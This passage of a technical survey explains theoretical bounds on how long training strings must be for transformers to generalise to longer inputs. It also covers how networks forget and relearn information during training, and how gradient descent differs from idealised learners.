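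For $n = 5$ the bound is 8, and the following pair reaches it. Each automaton has states 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, starts in state 0, and moves to the next state on every letter. Only state 4 accepts. The automata differ in where they go from state 4:

| Automaton | Next state after 4 | Lengths of accepted strings |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0 | 4, 9, 14, … |
| $B$ | 1 | 4, 8, 12, … |

Among strings of length at most 7, $A$ and $B$ both accept exactly those of length 4. No automaton with fewer than five states can do this, so a learner with all these strings still has no reason to prefer $A$ to $B$. Adding the strings of length 8 is enough to distinguish the two, because the 511 binary strings of length at most 8 distinguish any two different languages that automata with up to five states recognise.

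### How long the training strings must be for transformers

The corresponding results for transformers and C-RASP vary widely:

| Class of rules | Training length that is enough |
|---|---|
| One-layer C-RASP programs of a simple form, with constants up to $T$ | Of the order of $T^2$ |
| Two-layer programs of a restricted form with $K$ heads | $T^{O(K)}$ |
| All C-RASP programs with two or more layers | Finite, but with no computable bound |
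| Transformers with fixed numerical precision | Exponential in their size |

Chen and colleagues proved the first two bounds. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved the last two results. To prove the result in the third row, they turned any polynomial equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide this for all equations, so none can decide whether a program is equivalent to one that accepts nothing. The exponential bound in the last row cannot be improved in the worst case.

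If approximate agreement is enough, more explicit bounds are possible. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, ask when two Limit Transformers that nearly agree on short strings must nearly agree on all strings. Their argument replaces a long string by a short one on which both behave almost as before. If the output depends only on the share of each letter, for example, a string of 3,000 $a$s and 1,000 $b$s behaves like one of three $a$s and one $b$. For one layer with finite precision, they prove that a training length of the order of the larger of two quantities is enough. One is $2^{p/\gamma}$, where $p$ is the number of bits of precision and $\gamma$ the smallest gap between different attention scores. The other is

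$$\Delta^7 s^6 \left(\frac{L\tau}{\varepsilon}\right)^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the period of the positional encodings, $s$ the number of letters in the alphabet, $L$ a measure of the weights, $\tau$ the reach of the distance-based attention, and $\varepsilon$ the allowed error. Doubling the period multiplies this second quantity by 128, although the result is only an upper bound.

Izzo and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to average the symbols at every $\Delta$-th position. As the test strings grew longer, the error rose to a plateau. Longer training strings lowered the plateau, and a larger $\Delta$ raised it. The direction of each effect matches the bound, but the experiments do not test its exponents.

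### Many short strings or fewer long ones

A learner given every string up to an exponential length would see a doubly exponential number of examples. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues reduce this to a single exponential for fixed-precision transformers in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026). They prove that two different rules always disagree on some string with a short compressed form, such as "$a$ repeated a million times, then $b$", so the learner needs only these strings, which are far fewer.

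The bound on the number of examples also helps explain why transformers fail on some tasks where the theory predicts length generalisation. One such task is recognising strings with an even number of $a$s, and at most $2k$ of them. A C-RASP program exists for every $k$, but trained transformers fail to generalise even for moderate $k$. The program has to list the cases 0, 2, 4, …, $2k$, so its size grows in proportion to $k$ and the bound grows exponentially in $k$. Checking whether a string has more than $k$ $a$s only requires the number $k$ written in binary, so the bound is polynomial in $k$, and transformers generalise almost perfectly. Both bounds are upper limits, so they do not prove that the first task needs exponentially many examples.

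Real training uses a random sample. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, bound the error in terms of both the number of strings $N$ and their maximum length $K$. They compare the trained network with the target through a partially ordered automaton, which never returns to a state it has left. Let $C$ be a limit on how many times this automaton can change state, and $s$ the number of letters. For uniformly random strings, the error on longer strings is at most

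$$\frac{\text{constant}}{N \cdot a}, \qquad a = \Pr\big(\text{at least } C \text{ successes in } K \text{ trials with chance } 1/s\big).$$

With two letters and $C = 10$, $a$ is 1/1,024 for strings of length 10 and about 0.59 for length 20. Doubling the length therefore reduces the required number of strings by a factor of about 600. If $K$ is less than $C$, $a$ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee for any number of strings.

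Henry and colleagues tested this with ordinary gradient-based training. One task was to detect whether a string contained all 15 letters of an alphabet, so a positive example needed at least 15 letters. On test strings five times as long as the training strings, networks trained on longer strings could do as well as those trained on many more short ones. The benefit of extra length levels off once most training strings are long enough to be informative.

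### What counts as a mind change in a network

A network's weights change at almost every training step, so if the weights were its hypothesis, it would change its mind constantly. Comparing the functions that the network computes avoids this, as behaviourally correct learning does, but nobody can check a network on infinitely many inputs. A practical definition uses a finite test set $D$. Let $f_t(x)$ be the network's most probable answer to $x$ after $t$ training steps. A *behavioural mind change* on $D$ occurs at step $t$ if

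$$f_t(x) \neq f_{t-1}(x) \quad\text{for some } x \in D.$$

The number of mind changes counted depends on the test set. Testing strings only up to length 7 would miss a switch from automaton $A$ to automaton $B$, while testing all strings up to length 8 would detect any change between languages of five-state automata. For large networks, no such small test set can detect every change. Researchers also usually compare saved versions of a network that are many training steps apart, so they miss changes that reverse in between.

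### Forgetting and relearning during training

Networks often lose correct answers soon after the training data change. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that when training switches to facts about new individuals, performance on the earlier data collapses within a few hundred steps, before the network has learned much about the new individuals.

Some of this loss reverses. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a pretrained language model learned new facts about invented people without further training on old facts. Its recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as it learned the new ones, and then slowly eroded. The collapse and recovery form a U-shape in behaviour. When the new facts concerned real products, the collapse did not reverse. The authors argue that the kind of product hints at the kind of manufacturer, so a general shift towards the new answers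 remains useful. Invented people offer no such hint, so the network has to learn each fact separately.

Reversals also happen to individual items. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses could be extracted from a model during training. The model kept forgetting addresses it had memorised, and some became extractable again when later training text overlapped with them.

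Two networks can lose the same answers but retain very different amounts of what they learned. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on English and French and then on English alone. After a short period of English-only training, a model could recover its French almost immediately, but after a long one it needed almost as much French training as a model that had never been trained on the language. A count of lost answers would include both cases, although only the second model had lost most of its French.

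In these fine-tuning experiments, the new data leave out what the network forgets. A text can also omit a string for any length of time, but a learner with full memory would still keep it. More surprisingly, *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) describes rules that language models learn and then lose during pretraining, even though examples keep appearing. The authors suspect that a competing tendency displaces the rules without erasing them. A conservative learner would not drop a hypothesis that still fits the data, but the comparison is loose because ordinary text contains exceptions to many rules.

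Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, can have a similar effect. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that models can lose the ability to solve problems they are training on, and that the extent of the loss varies between settings.

The U-shape theorems apply to learners that succeed on every text for every language in a class. Nobody has shown that a network trained in the usual way does this, so the theorems do not settle whether networks could avoid such reversals.

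### Where gradient descent differs from the idealised learners

Networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. This resembles an iterative learner, whose next hypothesis depends on its previous one and the newest data. The minimum-complexity interpolator, however, checks every candidate against all the data, so it never forgets an example. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that continuing to train on the original kind of data, or on similar text that the model generates itself, greatly reduced forgetting, provided the model was large enough. Most of these experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters.

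The order of the training data also matters for neural networks, whereas the learners in Yang, Li and colleagues' framework are set-driven, meaning that their hypothesis depends only on which labelled inputs they have received. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, supervised training on shuffled examples left less unrecovered forgetting than training on the same examples in order, in all six combinations of model and subject.

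Gradient descent does not search for the simplest rule. Chen and colleagues note that finding the smallest automaton is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to do what their interpolator does in every case. Huang and colleagues' procedure penalises attention between distant positions. Standard training has no explicit penalty of this kind, but they argue that the usual random starting weights tend to keep the penalised term small. Henry and colleagues analyse a learner that draws random weights until some fit the data. This favours rules that many settings of the weights produce, but they call it an imperfect proxy for gradient descent. In their experiments, the amount of data the network needed depended strongly on the complexity of the target but little on the size of the trained network, although their bound grows with that size.

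Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues argue that impossibility results still apply to real training. If there is no computable bound for a learner that sees every string up to some length and can search without limit, there is none for a learner that has only a sample and gradient descent. This is correct for guarantees that cover a whole class of rules, but a network may still do well on the particular rules its training favours.

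The positive results do not transfer in the same way, because a network may fit all its training strings with a more complex rule than necessary. Henry and colleagues say that even for the idealised learners, the constants in their bounds are too large for realistic predictions about specific models. A developer can use these bounds to judge which of two tasks is likely to need longer training strings, but has to find the required length by experiment.
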